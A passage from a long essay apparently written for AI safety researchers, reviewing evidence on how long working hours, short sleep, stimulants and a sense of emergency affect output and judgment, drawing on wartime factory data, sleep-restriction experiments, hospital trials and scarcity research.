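About ten weeks after the order, the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, was asking firms to cut hours. He warned that if people kept working seven-day weeks of 70 hours or more, the strain would rapidly reduce how much each could do. He suggested 55 hours. A year later, Winston Churchill said that output per head was a third higher than in the weeks after Dunkirk, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Britain's War Production* (1941). Factories had gained machines and trained workers by then, so rest can explain only part of the increase. The official history,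 Inman's *Labour in the Munitions Industries* (1957), heads its pages on 1939–40 "Long Hours the Badge of Patriotism" and those on the next three years "Efforts to Limit Hours of Work".

The Spectator describes one workplace where managers cut the scheduled week from 66.7 hours to 56.5. Hours actually worked fell from 58.2 to 51.2, and total output rose by 22%. Pencavel's curves would predict a 7% to 9% fall in output. Perhaps the benefits of rest built up over months, which a week-by-week comparison would miss, or perhaps the managers also changed something else. The case came from an association that promoted labor laws, so this single favorable example is weak evidence.

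In 1944 Clement Attlee told Parliament that, except in brief emergencies, men doing manual work should work no more than 60 to 65 hours a week and women no more than 55 to 60. He added that researchers had not yet settled whether going below those limits would raise output further (Hansard, 1944).

American evidence on the marginal hour is similar. The Business Roundtable's *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980) cites a government study of factories in the 1940s. Beyond eight hours a day and 48 a week, people doing light work usually needed three more hours to produce what they normally did in two. In heavy work, they needed two more hours to produce one hour's normal output. The extra hours might have been a bad deal for an employer paying overtime, but they still raised total output.

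The Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also tracked overtime on building projects week by week, which bears on another claim from the forum argument, that long hours help for about 12 weeks and then backfire. The table converts each week's output into hours of work at the normal rate, so a crew on an ordinary schedule scores 40.

| Weeks on overtime | 50-hour schedule | 60-hour schedule |
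|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
| 3–4 | 45.0 | 51.6 |
| 5–6 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| 7–8 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| 9–10 | 37.6 | 39.6 |

By the ninth week, a crew working 60 hours a week got slightly less done than it would have working 40. The commenter's 12 weeks is therefore a little too long as an estimate of when the extra hours stop raising output, at least for builders.

The crew was still ahead after ten weeks. It had done about 472 hours' worth of work, which would have taken almost 12 weeks on the ordinary schedule. The Roundtable concluded that a 60-hour schedule delays completion after about two months, but its table doesn't show this. If the crew kept losing 0.4 hours a week, as in the last row, the early gains would last more than three years. On the 50-hour schedule, the early gains would be gone by about week 20.

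The crew's pace after the overtime ends could matter more. Suppose the crew goes back to 40 hours but stays as slow as in week ten, at 66% of its normal rate. It would lose almost 14 hours' worth of work a week and cancel the whole gain from the overtime in a little over five weeks. If everyone instead recovers over a long weekend, a two-month sprint is worthwhile. The Roundtable has no figures on recovery, which are the figures someone planning a sprint needs most.

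It does include one encouraging example of a day off. A crew on a 70-hour schedule was working at 86% of its target rate when managers closed the site for a Sunday. The following week, the crew reached 99%. If the closure meant ten fewer hours of work, the crew got almost as much done in six days as it had in seven.

These figures deserve some suspicion. The Roundtable's members paid for construction and disliked paying overtime, and the report gives averages but not the number of projects they cover. Overtime also attracted less skilled workers from elsewhere, so some of the decline may have had little to do with fatigue.

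### Calls, clients and software

Call-center work is less physical than munitions work but involves a stream of unfamiliar problems. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company over 33,123 working days. A planning department set schedules based on forecasts of customer demand, so agents mostly didn't choose to work longer on days when they felt sharp. The economists compared each agent's work on different days.

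When an agent worked 1% longer, the number of calls rose by 0.9%. At that rate, doubling an agent's time on calls from four hours to eight raises the number of calls by about 87%. Agents slowed down a little as the day went on, but fewer of their customers had to call back, so some of the slowdown may have come from giving better answers. The slowdown was larger for agents in their first year. It didn't carry over to the next day, and the economists found no threshold at which it suddenly got worse.

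The agents averaged 17.7 hours a week on calls, and most worked part time, so the study can't show what happens at 60 hours. It is good evidence that mild fatigue starts even in short weeks, though the effect disappeared when the economists counted breaks as working time.

The evidence on people who work very long weeks is mostly correlational. Fortune's *How many hours should you be working* (2011) reports that among chief executives of large Italian firms, a 1% rise in hours went with a rise of more than 2% in revenue per employee. Time spent meeting employees accounted for the link, while time with consultants and other outsiders didn't help. A larger study of 1,114 chief executives found a much weaker relationship, with 10% more hours going with 3.3% higher company productivity. These correlations might also arise because well-run companies give their chief executives more to do.

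*Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (Reid, 2015) helps separate hours from reputation, using performance reviews and more than 100 interviews from a large consulting firm. Some men worked much less than the firm expected but let their colleagues believe otherwise, for example by finding local clients who required no travel. Their reviews were as good as those of men who did work all the time. People who openly asked for lighter schedules got worse reviews.

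Managers at that firm clearly rewarded the appearance of long hours. It is harder to tell whether the extra hours produced anything, because reviews are managers' opinions, and the men who worked less without being penalized may have been unusually efficient. A safety organization that judges commitment by who answers messages at midnight could also make the mistake of rewarding the appearance of long hours.

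In *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required*, Perlow and Porter (2009) changed consultants' schedules at the Boston Consulting Group. One team had to take a full day off midweek, and other teams had to keep one evening a week free of work. The consultants reported more job satisfaction, better communication and better work for clients. The teams also began holding regular meetings about how the work was going, which may have helped as much as the time off. The experiments are a good reason to try a protected evening, but they don't show whether it is better to work 50 hours or 65.

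Software development is closer to much of AI safety work. Kuutila and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Time pressure in software engineering* and found that most of the better studies reported faster work and lower quality under time pressure. Time pressure isn't the same as long hours, since a programmer can rush through a six-hour day. But trading quality for speed is familiar near a deadline, and a count of finished features would show the gain in speed but not the loss in quality.

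The largest test of shorter weeks is a six-month trial in which 141 organizations in six countries gave 2,896 employees a four-day week at full pay. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan et al., 2025) compares them with employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved. However, the main results concern well-being, not output, and the organizations had volunteered and the employees rated themselves. The organizations also spent about two months before the trial cutting unnecessary meetings and other waste, which an AI safety group could do while keeping a five-day week.

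Reviews of this wider literature are cautious. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Working Long Hours* says that excessive hours go with lower productivity, but nobody has proved they cause it. In *The seventh day*, Taris (2018) adds that the effects differ between groups, such as between people with well-designed, pleasant jobs and everyone else. He sees no real problem with occasional long hours, provided people have enough time to recover.

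### Four hours of concentration

Research has no unit of output as easy to count as a fuse part or a finished call, so people often rely on a rule that nobody can concentrate for more than about four hours a day. The rule goes back to *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues, who asked violin students at a Berlin music academy to keep diaries. The better students practiced alone for about three and a half hours a day, far more than students training to be music teachers.

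Practice was only part of the violinists' working day. They also had lessons, rehearsals and performances, and spent about 50 hours a week on music altogether. Nobody had them practice for six hours to see what would happen. An independent check found that many of the studies the paper relied on were tiny and used monotonous tasks, such as memorizing digits, and found no reason to believe in a limit of three and a half or four hours.

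The productivity coach Lynette Bye quotes the check in *How long can people usefully work*. She looked for something better and called the result "the blog equivalent of a null finding". She guesses that the value of an added hour drops steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week, and that extra hours start to reduce total output between 50 and 70. She acknowledges that this rests on two sets of data, the munition workers and the 1,114 chief executives.

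Some of the studies are about learning, which matters to anyone hoping that long hours will make them an expert sooner. In one, postmen who practiced typing for one hour a day needed 34.9 hours to learn the keyboard, while those who practiced for four hours a day needed 49.7. The second group learned less per hour but finished in 12 days instead of 35. A newcomer to AI safety with a job interview in two weeks is therefore better off cramming, while one with a year is better off spreading the work out.

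In another study, army students who spent four hours a day on telegraphy learned as much as students who spent seven. The first group studied something else in the other three hours, so the limit applied to one subject and not to the whole day. By analogy, a researcher stuck on a proof after lunch might still review a colleague's code well.

Bye puts more trust in what productive people told her. They commonly reported spending three to five hours a day on intense work on their top priority, and several more doing easier work or following their curiosity. She knows people who consistently do eight to twelve focused hours a day, but most of them are chronically stressed about their work. She can't tell whether the hours cause the stress or stressed people work more to cope with it.

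One of her readers could spend 12 hours a day on a hobby but no more than eight on a job, and blamed the difference on meetings, artificial deadlines and unclear assignments. If that is typical, an organization might increase output more by fixing those problems than by lengthening the workday.

Surveys of scientists don't settle whether long hours raise output. Times Higher Education cites one survey in which full-time US academics reported working 55 hours a week and another in which those at Boise State University reported 61, but finds little evidence that long hours bring better results. An often-quoted survey from around 1950, by the psychologists Raymond Van Zelst and Willard Kerr, found that scientists who spent 10 to 20 hours a week at their workplace published more than those who spent 35. But the number of papers is a poor measure of good ideas, and hours at the workplace are a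 poor measure of hours worked, because scientists also read and write at home.

### What a safety researcher can take from this

Holden Karnofsky's estimate that working harder can often add at most 25% to output looks reasonable beside these numbers. If someone goes from 40 hours to 60 and gets 25% more done, each extra hour produces half as much as an ordinary one, as in heavy work in the American factories. The munition workers did better, producing roughly 40% more in 60 hours than in 40 if they had Sundays off. But Karnofsky was judging from experience, and neither his figure nor theirs is a measurement of research output.

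The factory and call-center results apply best to safety jobs with steady, countable work. Someone who labels thousands of model outputs or answers applications to a training program will probably get nearly 25% more done in 50 hours than in 40.

A weekly day off is probably worthwhile for almost everyone. The munition workers and the building crew both benefited from one, and trying it carries little risk. Both groups did physical work, and nobody has run the same test on people who design experiments, but they probably need rest too.

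The exact limits don't apply to researchers, who have no reason to think that their own output peaks at 63 hours or that their ninth week of overtime will be the first to add nothing. They could tire sooner, because hard thinking is unlike machining fuse parts, or later, because they like the work and can stop for a walk.

The studies are least useful for the decisions that matter most in research, such as which experiments to run. When munition workers got tired, they made fewer parts, and the drop appeared in wage records. A tired researcher can write as much code as usual for an experiment that was never worth running, and measuring output would not reveal the mistake. There is better evidence on the separate question of whether lost sleep makes such mistakes more likely.

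Bye advises people to experiment on themselves, as she did. She wrote for one hour a day for two days, then four hours a day for two days, then eight, and tracked her words per hour. This kind of test can reveal a large effect within a day, such as an afternoon in which almost nothing gets written. But a short trial misses harm that builds up slowly, and word count is a poor measure of quality.

Small differences between schedules are also very hard to detect. Suppose a researcher could score their output accurately each week, and the score varied by about 30% between weeks for reasons unrelated to hours. They would need about 140 weeks on each schedule to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in output between 50-hour and 60-hour weeks. Even a 25% difference would take about 23 weeks on each schedule. The total of 46 weeks is nearly a third of the time available to someone who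 expects AGI in three years.

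## Whether lost sleep damages judgment

Sleep is easier to study than working hours because volunteers will live in a laboratory for weeks and let researchers set their bedtimes. The results matter to anyone planning a sprint because spending two fewer hours in bed each night frees 14 hours a week, almost half the difference between a 40-hour week and a 70-hour one.

### Two weeks of short nights

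Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, randomly assigned healthy young adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 days. Another group went three nights without sleep. Nobody was allowed to nap.

Every two hours, people took a ten-minute test in which they had to respond as soon as a signal appeared. The researchers counted any response that took half a second or longer as a lapse of attention. People don't get noticeably better at this test with practice, so a worse score is a fairly reliable sign of tiredness.

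The eight-hour group hardly changed. The other groups lapsed more as the days went by, and the four-hour group deteriorated fastest. After two weeks, its members lapsed nearly as often as people who had been awake for 88 hours, according to *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005).

People were largely unaware of this. They felt sleepier after the first short nights, but only slightly more so after that. The four-hour group did much worse than the six-hour group but gave similar ratings of sleepiness. Someone ten days into a sprint who says they have got used to five hours a night may really feel that way while their performance is still impaired.

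Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total hours people spent awake beyond about 15.8 a day. By that rule, someone awake for 18 hours a day builds up about 30 extra hours in two weeks, as many as someone who stays up for 46 hours in a row.

Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues published a similar experiment the same year, in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*. They gave 66 people with commercial driver's licenses three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. The table compares the two experiments. Its figures for how much people actually slept in the first one come from *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003).

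| Experiment | Hours in bed | Hours asleep | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dongen, 14 days | 8 | 6.7 | Almost unchanged |
| | 6 | 5.5 | Kept getting worse |
| | 4 | 3.9 | Kept getting worse, and faster |
| Belenky, 7 days | 9 | 7.9 | Unchanged |
| | 7 | 6.3 | Slightly slower, then stable |
| | 5 | 4.7 | Slower, then stable |
| | 3 | 2.9 | Kept getting worse |

Belenky's team thought the brain adapts to moderately short nights by settling at a lower level of performance. Van Dongen's team saw no leveling off in attention. Belenky's team may have stopped too early. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people with 5 hours in bed and people with 6.5 hours got worse at the same rate in the first week. In the second week, the rate more than doubled in the 5-hour group and stayed about the same in the 6.5-hour group. A one-week trial would therefore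 have understated the effect of five-hour nights.

The case against seven hours in bed is much weaker. Belenky's seven-hour group didn't lapse more often than it had before the week of restriction, and during that week it was never significantly slower than the nine-hour group.

Recovery took longer than a weekend. Belenky's volunteers who had been kept on short nights still hadn't returned to their starting level after three nights of eight hours in bed. Van Dongen and Dinges also found incomplete recovery after two nights, but warned that a few unusually vulnerable people could have produced that result.

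People seem to recover faster from a single night without sleep. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed up all night. Three hours in bed the next night restored their reaction times but not their error rates, and a further night of eight hours restored both. One all-nighter before a deadline may therefore do less lasting harm than two weeks of five-hour nights, provided the person then gets enough sleep.

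### People who cope, and people who think they do

Some people tolerate lost sleep better than others. Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 19 adults stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, weeks apart. Stable differences between people explained about two-thirds of the variation in their attention. People's performance when rested was a poor predictor of how well they would cope. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* describes a 45-day simulated space mission in which crew members' attention was worse after five-hour nights than after eight-hour nights, except among the best-performing third.

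A founder who says that five hours of sleep is enough may be right. But the people whose attention held up best weren't always the ones whose working memory held up best, so a good score on a reaction test is weak evidence of good judgment.

Practice can also hide the effect of lost sleep on test scores. Van Dongen's volunteers did sums in addition to the attention test. The eight-hour group got steadily better at them, the six-hour group improved less, and the four-hour group barely improved. Without the eight-hour group for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that sleeping four hours did no harm, since nobody's score fell.

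The same thing could happen to a new hire at a safety organization who sleeps five hours a night. After a month they notice that they write code faster than when they started, but they don't see how much faster they would have become on eight hours. Arjun Panickssery's argument that long hours help people learn sooner is therefore weaker if the extra hours come out of sleep. After two nights of recovery sleep, both short-sleep groups still lagged behind at sums, which suggests that they had learned less and weren't merely tired.

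A short test can also miss the effects of lost sleep. In *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, people who had slept too little all week did about as well as rested people in the first ten minutes of an attention test on Friday. In the last ten minutes they lapsed more often, even if they had been taking naps.

### From attention to judgment

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, by Lim and Dinges, combined studies of people who had gone up to two days without sleep. The effect on lapses of attention, such as failing to press a button within half a second, was large, at almost 0.8 standard deviations, but researchers rarely need to react that fast. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was about 0.1 standard deviations, small enough to be chance.

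Repeated short nights produce a similar pattern. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, they harmed sustained attention more than working memory, and they impaired performance on harder versions of the memory task no more than on easy ones. These results are evidence against the claim that tired people can't reason.

One explanation is that reasoning tests, unlike most research, supply all the relevant information and have a right answer that doesn't change. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne (1999) had ten people play a marketing game that required them to revise their plans as new information came in. After 32 to 36 hours awake, the players stuck to plans that had stopped working and their results collapsed, although they did as well as ever on a test of critical reasoning.

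Paul Whitney and colleagues (2015) had 26 people learn from feedback when to respond and when to hold back, then reversed the rules without telling them. Rested participants worked out what had happened, but those who had missed two nights of sleep had great difficulty, which their lapses of attention couldn't explain. Their bodies also reacted less to the feedback, an effect Whitney's team called "feedback blunting".

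Other experiments have had similar results. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks pay off. The review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that sleep-deprived people are worse at learning to choose the good decks. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that sleep-deprived volunteers had particular difficulty using feedback that a choice had gone wrong.

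Anna Salamon fears that long hours lead to this kind of mistake. An alignment researcher whose method fails three times needs to learn from the third failure, but one with feedback blunting might just run the experiment a fourth time.

This evidence is limited because most of it comes from small groups of people who hadn't slept at all. Few people in AI safety stay up for two nights, even in a sprint. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* is more relevant because its volunteers slept, but for less time than usual. They still responded to rewards, but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over time. If that holds up, a tired researcher might pursue whichever result looked good yesterday and overlook the pattern in the past month's results.

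Losing sleep also impairs memory. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* combines two sets of studies and reports that losing sleep before learning something reduced memory of it by about 0.6 standard deviations, while losing sleep afterward reduced it by about 0.3. Someone who stays up late to finish a report and reads papers the next morning may have to read them again.

### Hospitals and a data-entry office

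Trainee doctors have long worked shifts of 24 hours or more, so the effects of lost sleep can be studied in hospitals as well as in the laboratory. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) compared two schedules for interns in intensive care. Interns made about 36% more serious medical errors on the traditional schedule, which included these long shifts, than on a schedule without them.

Later trials didn't repeat this success. In the FIRST trial (2016), 117 American surgical training programs followed either the standard limits on shifts or more flexible rules that allowed longer ones. Death or serious complications followed 9.0% of operations under the standard rules and 9.1% under the flexible ones. The iCOMPARE trial (2019), in internal medicine, likewise found that flexible rules did not meaningfully raise patients' death rates.

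In ROSTERS (2020), a trial in six pediatric intensive care units, residents made about 50% more serious errors on a schedule that eliminated the long shifts. They also had more patients each on that schedule, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took this into account. A hospital that shortens shifts without hiring more doctors may leave its doctors less tired but overloaded. An AI safety team could make the same mistake by cutting its hours and keeping the same deadline.

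These trials tested shift rules rather than sleep itself. Interns in iCOMPARE averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a difference of about eleven minutes, which is unlikely to save many lives. Doctors at the end of a 24-hour shift are also tired from the work itself, so even Landrigan's result can't show how much of the harm came from lost sleep.

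In a field study in Chennai, India, Pedro Bessone and colleagues (2021) hired low-income adults to do data entry. The workers spent eight hours a night in bed but slept only about five and a half, because heat, noise and other disturbances kept waking them. The researchers gave some of them information, encouragement and help making their homes better for sleeping. This group slept 27 minutes more a night for three weeks.

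The extra sleep had no detectable effect on their productivity, thinking, decisions or well-being, and they worked slightly less. But people who took short afternoon naps at the office were more productive, thought more clearly and felt better, though they spent less time working.

The Chennai trial seriously challenges the assumption that every extra half hour of sleep makes up for the time it takes. But the extra sleep was probably as broken as the rest, and data entry requires little planning, so the trial doesn't show that five and a half hours is enough for a well-housed researcher. It does suggest that a nap room may be a better use of an employer's money than advice about bedtimes.

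### Guzey's case for sleeping less

Alexey Guzey, a writer who had earlier published a detailed attack on the book *Why We Sleep*, went much further in *Theses on sleep* (2022). He had cut his sleep from about 7.5 hours a night to just under six, and calculated that this gave him the equivalent of 33 more waking days a year.

His best argument is that most sleep experiments are small and the researchers rarely commit in advance to how they will analyze the data, which makes it easy to find an effect that isn't there. The only long experiment he could find whose researchers did commit in advance was the trial in Chennai. He also argues that feeling bad after a short night proves little, because people feel bad after a hard run too. And when someone sleeps badly and then gets nothing done, stress or low motivation may have caused both.

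Someone who works 50 hours a week could add 10.5 hours by sleeping 90 minutes less each night and spending all the extra time working. They would get more done unless their average output per hour fell by more than 17%, and a few more lapses on a reaction test don't show that it would fall that far. For someone labeling model outputs, the trade could conceivably be worthwhile.

Guzey overreaches when he dismisses as pure propaganda the idea that lost sleep makes people stupid. His evidence includes solo sailors who race on about five hours of sleep a day, and his own test of sleeping four hours a night for about two weeks, in which he found no change in his abilities. He cautions that his brain may be unusual and accepts that the severe sleep loss common among doctors causes errors.

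Natália Mendonça replied in *Counter theses on sleep* (2022) that Guzey trusts sleep research when it undermines *Why We Sleep* and distrusts it when it finds harm. She also mocked his comparison with exercise, pointing out that stubbing a toe stresses the body too and nobody recommends it. Also, nobody knows how the sailors fared in the long run.

Her main evidence comes from meta-analyses of experiments that shortened people's sleep. In the first, by Lowe and colleagues, sustained attention fell by about 0.4 standard deviations and executive functioning, which includes planning and self-control, by about 0.3. People did not appear to adapt as the short nights continued. There was too little evidence to detect an effect on impulsive decisions or intelligence.

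Mendonça has the stronger argument about whether short sleep can impair thinking, but it applies less clearly to the particular trade Guzey made. People in those studies slept an average of 3.8 hours less than recommended, while Guzey was about two hours short. A smaller loss probably does less harm, but nobody in the debate could say how much less.

One of her readers tried it, cutting their sleep to about six and a half hours. They felt good but noticed a slip of working memory every day or two. Three years later they still felt good and still recommended the experiment to friends, but after a six-hour night they couldn't read in bed the next evening without falling asleep. One would expect this from either someone who needs little sleep or someone who has stopped noticing that they are tired.

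Mendonça's most important warning is for people prone to bipolar disorder, because a night without sleep can trigger mania in them. Mania often feels like being very productive on very little sleep, so a person who judges the experiment by how they feel may mistake the first symptom of mania for a sign that it is working.

### Caffeine and prescription stimulants

Stimulants reliably make tired people more alert, and caffeine also seems to help them with complex tasks. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* combines trials in sleep-deprived military personnel. Caffeine improved their performance on tasks such as logical reasoning and learning by about half a standard deviation compared with a placebo.

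William Killgore and colleagues (2012) kept 54 people awake for 44 hours, then gave each of them a large dose of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, the wakefulness drug modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs made people feel less sleepy and restored much of their attention, but none improved their choices in the gambling task. Those choices returned to normal only after people slept.

That combination is worrying for someone making decisions at midnight, because the drug can make them feel fine and approve the experiment when they might otherwise have felt too tired to continue and gone to bed. Coffee is a reasonable way to get through known tasks after a bad night, such as checking citations before a deadline, but feeling alert after drinking it is a poor reason to decide that night what the team will do next year.

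These results come from single doses given to people who had missed more than a night of sleep. They don't show how amphetamines affect someone who takes them daily and sleeps six hours, or someone who takes them for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and sleeps normally.

### How often a long week cuts sleep

A 70-hour week doesn't have to reduce sleep. A researcher who lives near the office, has no children and orders dinner might sleep as well as before, but a parent who works until midnight and gets up with a toddler at six will not.

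The interns in Landrigan's study give a rough idea of how much sleep people lose when they work longer hours. Steven Lockley and colleagues (2004) reported that the new schedule cut the interns' working week from about 85 hours to 65, and that they slept 5.8 hours more a week. That is about 18 minutes of sleep for each hour of work. At that rate, someone who went from working 40 hours a week to 70 would sleep about 75 minutes less a night, which is how much less Van Dongen's six-hour group slept than the eight-hour group.

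That is probably too pessimistic for AI safety, because the interns worked through the night and most researchers don't. Among British civil servants, Marianna Virtanen and colleagues (2009) found that people working more than 55 hours a week were about twice as likely to start sleeping too little as those working 35 to 40, although the estimate was imprecise. Long hours raise the risk, but many people who work them still sleep enough.

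Many people who don't work long hours also sleep too little. In an American poll cited by Van Dongen and colleagues, 15% of adults said they slept less than six hours on weekdays. A researcher who works 40 hours a week but lies awake worrying about AI may be less able to choose a project well than a colleague who works 60 hours and sleeps soundly.

The sleep experiments are no argument against a sprint for people who still sleep enough. But people can lose sleep without noticing, because bedtime can slip by 20 minutes a week without anyone deciding to sleep less. A team that plans to work 70 hours a week could ask people to write down when they go to bed and get up, since how tired they feel is a poor guide to how much sleep they are losing.

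## Whether a sense of emergency damages strategy

In June 2026, Elias Schmied argued in *A simple argument for trying less hard* that the harder researchers try, the more likely they are to misjudge a project because they badly want it to work. Most arguments against overwork are about burnout, but Schmied's would apply even to someone who is well rested and never burns out.

### Schmied's argument

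It has three premises:

1. People trying to improve the long-term future, including many in AI safety, don't know whether their work helps or harms.

2. They should therefore watch their own beliefs closely, to avoid doing harm on balance.

3. Working very hard toward a goal biases those beliefs and leaves less time to question them.

Schmied concludes that, all else being equal, they should try less hard.

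Safety work can backfire in many ways. A bad law can be worse than none, campaigners can turn people against their cause, and safety research can speed up AI development. Schmied's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Schmied is skeptical of several such worries but thinks nobody can ignore them. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who puts the odds that his own work does more good than harm at barely better than even.

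A simple calculation shows why near-even odds matter so much. Suppose a project will do either good or an equal amount of harm, and sprinting increases either effect by 25%. The table shows how much sprinting could lower the chance of doing good before the extra work stopped being worthwhile.

| Chance that the project helps | Drop that cancels the benefit of sprinting |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.2 percentage points |
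| 60% | 2 points |
| 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 8 points |

If someone's project has a 51% chance of helping, a change in judgment too small to notice would make the sprint a mistake. But the sprint would achieve little anyway, because the possible harm almost cancels the possible good. They would do ten times as much good on average by finding a project with a 60% chance of helping and working the same hours.

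The third premise has the least support. Schmied writes that the harder people push toward a goal, the more they bend the evidence. In a footnote, he calls this well known in psychology but cites no study, and adds that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence. He also speculates that wanting something and believing it are so closely related that people can't fully correct the bias by trying to be objective. He doesn't say how much less anyone should work, and allows that the arguments for trying harder might be stronger overall.

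### Objections and replies

One reader agreed with the argument but pointed out that checking your beliefs is also a way of trying hard, and suggested that people instead push less hard in a direction they have already chosen. Schmied was also unhappy with his framing, but doubted that a deliberate effort to be objective would achieve the same thing as trying less hard. If he is right, a researcher who works 60 hours and reserves five of them for doubts may spend those five hours finding reasons to continue, so it would be safer to have someone else look for the flaws.

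Another reader, Toby, thought it might be enough for the group to be rational, as in court, where each lawyer argues for a conclusion chosen in advance and the better argument is supposed to win. Schmied replied that a business fails if it misjudges its customers, but nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. He also guessed that the most influential people are often the ones who work hardest, so deferring to them could make the problem worse.

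That is a good answer for questions such as whether a treaty will make the next century safer. It is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a tool catches misbehaving AI agents, because if a researcher is too optimistic about the tool, a colleague can test it next week.

Toby also objected that doing nothing isn't neutral, because people are responsible for harm they fail to prevent. Schmied agreed that people shouldn't do nothing, and said that bias was one consideration to weigh against many others. Working less does reduce output. In the example above, if someone whose project has a 75% chance of helping cuts their output by a fifth, they would need to raise that chance to just over 81% to break even.

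Schmied would admire someone who works extremely hard and admits that they can't think clearly about what they are doing, so others should be careful about listening to them. An organization could act on this by letting people with lighter workloads decide which projects to continue.

### Why emergencies are attractive

A reviewer of *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* felt drawn to situations in which every move is forced. In a fire, for example, people just do whatever they can to put it out, without having to weigh difficult trade-offs or feel awkward. The reviewer had begun to notice this attraction even when acting on it wasn't worthwhile.

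The reviewer also thought that calling something an emergency is a powerful way to get attention and action, whether or not it is one. Anna Salamon made a similar point in a passage she cut from the post and published in the comments. People who are told to drop everything and warn their friends will spread the message partly because they were told to, as with a chain letter. People also judge arguments less well when rushed, so a bad argument may spread because nobody stops to examine it.

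Salamon didn't think this made any particular warning false. She recommended treating the message "this is an emergency, so do this" a little like a request for money. Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still ask why the danger requires them to work on this project this weekend.

OpenAI's founders may have adopted their strategy because they thought they had no choice. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. Eliezer Yudkowsky later complained that the launch had badly damaged humanity's chances by replacing a spirit of cooperation with a contest over who would build the technology.

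Defenders of OpenAI's founding can reply that Google would have had rivals anyway, and that it was better for one of them to care about safety. Nobody can test this. But the founders had about seven months to think in 2015, so if they were wrong, it is more likely because they assumed there would be a race than because they ran out of time.

People can also think ahead about emergencies. In *Emergency Thinking* (The Rumpus, 2011), Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry complains that governments use false claims of emergency to skip deliberation. She believes thinking and emergency action go well together. A lab that decides in advance who can stop a dangerous training run can act quickly without inventing a procedure during the emergency.

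### Does having too little time narrow attention?

In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that having too little of anything, including time, makes people concentrate on the pressing need and neglect everything else. They called this tunneling, and argued that scarcity also leaves people with less mental capacity for other things. If this is right, a researcher who feels short of time may finish this month's paper and never ask whether next year's plan makes sense.

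The main evidence for tunneling came from five experiments that Mullainathan and Shafir published with Anuj Shah in 2012. In one, people shot blueberries at targets on a screen. "Rich" players had 150 shots, 15 for each level, and "poor" players had 30, three for each level. Some players could borrow shots, but each borrowed shot used up two from their total budget. Poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot, but they borrowed much more and did worse when they could borrow. In other experiments, players who were short of time in a quiz borrowed too much of it.

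In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five experiments with hundreds of people in each. Nine of the 13 original results held up, two were much weaker, and two disappeared. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (2026), tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan reanalyzed the blueberry game and ran a new version of it.

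| Claim about people who have too little | 2019 replication | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Their minds tire, so they do worse on the next task | No, they did slightly better | Not tested |
| They focus more on using what they have | Yes | They aimed longer, but their shots were no better |
| They borrow too much | Yes | They had far more occasions to borrow |
| They overlook useful information | No clear effect | No sign of it |

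Poor players had scored more per shot only because they never reached the later shots on each level, when few targets were left. They ran out of shots with targets standing on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When poor players could borrow, they did so 69% of the time, while the few rich players who ran out always borrowed.

In the new version, poor and rich players had the same number of chances to buy insurance against losing points later. Poor players bought about as much worthwhile insurance as rich players, and less of the kind that cost more than it was worth. One would expect the opposite from people who couldn't think past the current level.

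Most findings also failed to replicate in a wider test of scarcity research. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 studies and got statistically significant results in four, most of them about money. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), they withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original, and acknowledged that two of the original results hadn't been significant either. The replications were all online, so they provide little evidence about people who are short of money or time for years.

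Studies of real hardship are mixed too. In *Scarcity*, Collins describes a study that tested low-income people before and after payday and found no difference in their thinking or the quality of their decisions. Tho Pesch and colleagues cite another study, which found that people were more likely just before payday to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla in a video.

This research therefore offers little support for tunneling, the idea that a feeling of scarcity narrows people's attention. It suggests a simpler problem, which is that a 70-hour schedule leaves no spare time. When a project takes longer than planned, a researcher with a free afternoon can use it, but one without must skip a review, lose sleep or miss the deadline. The busy researcher may choose as sensibly as anyone each time and still skip far more reviews in a year. Leaving some hours unscheduled would help even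 if tunneling doesn't exist.

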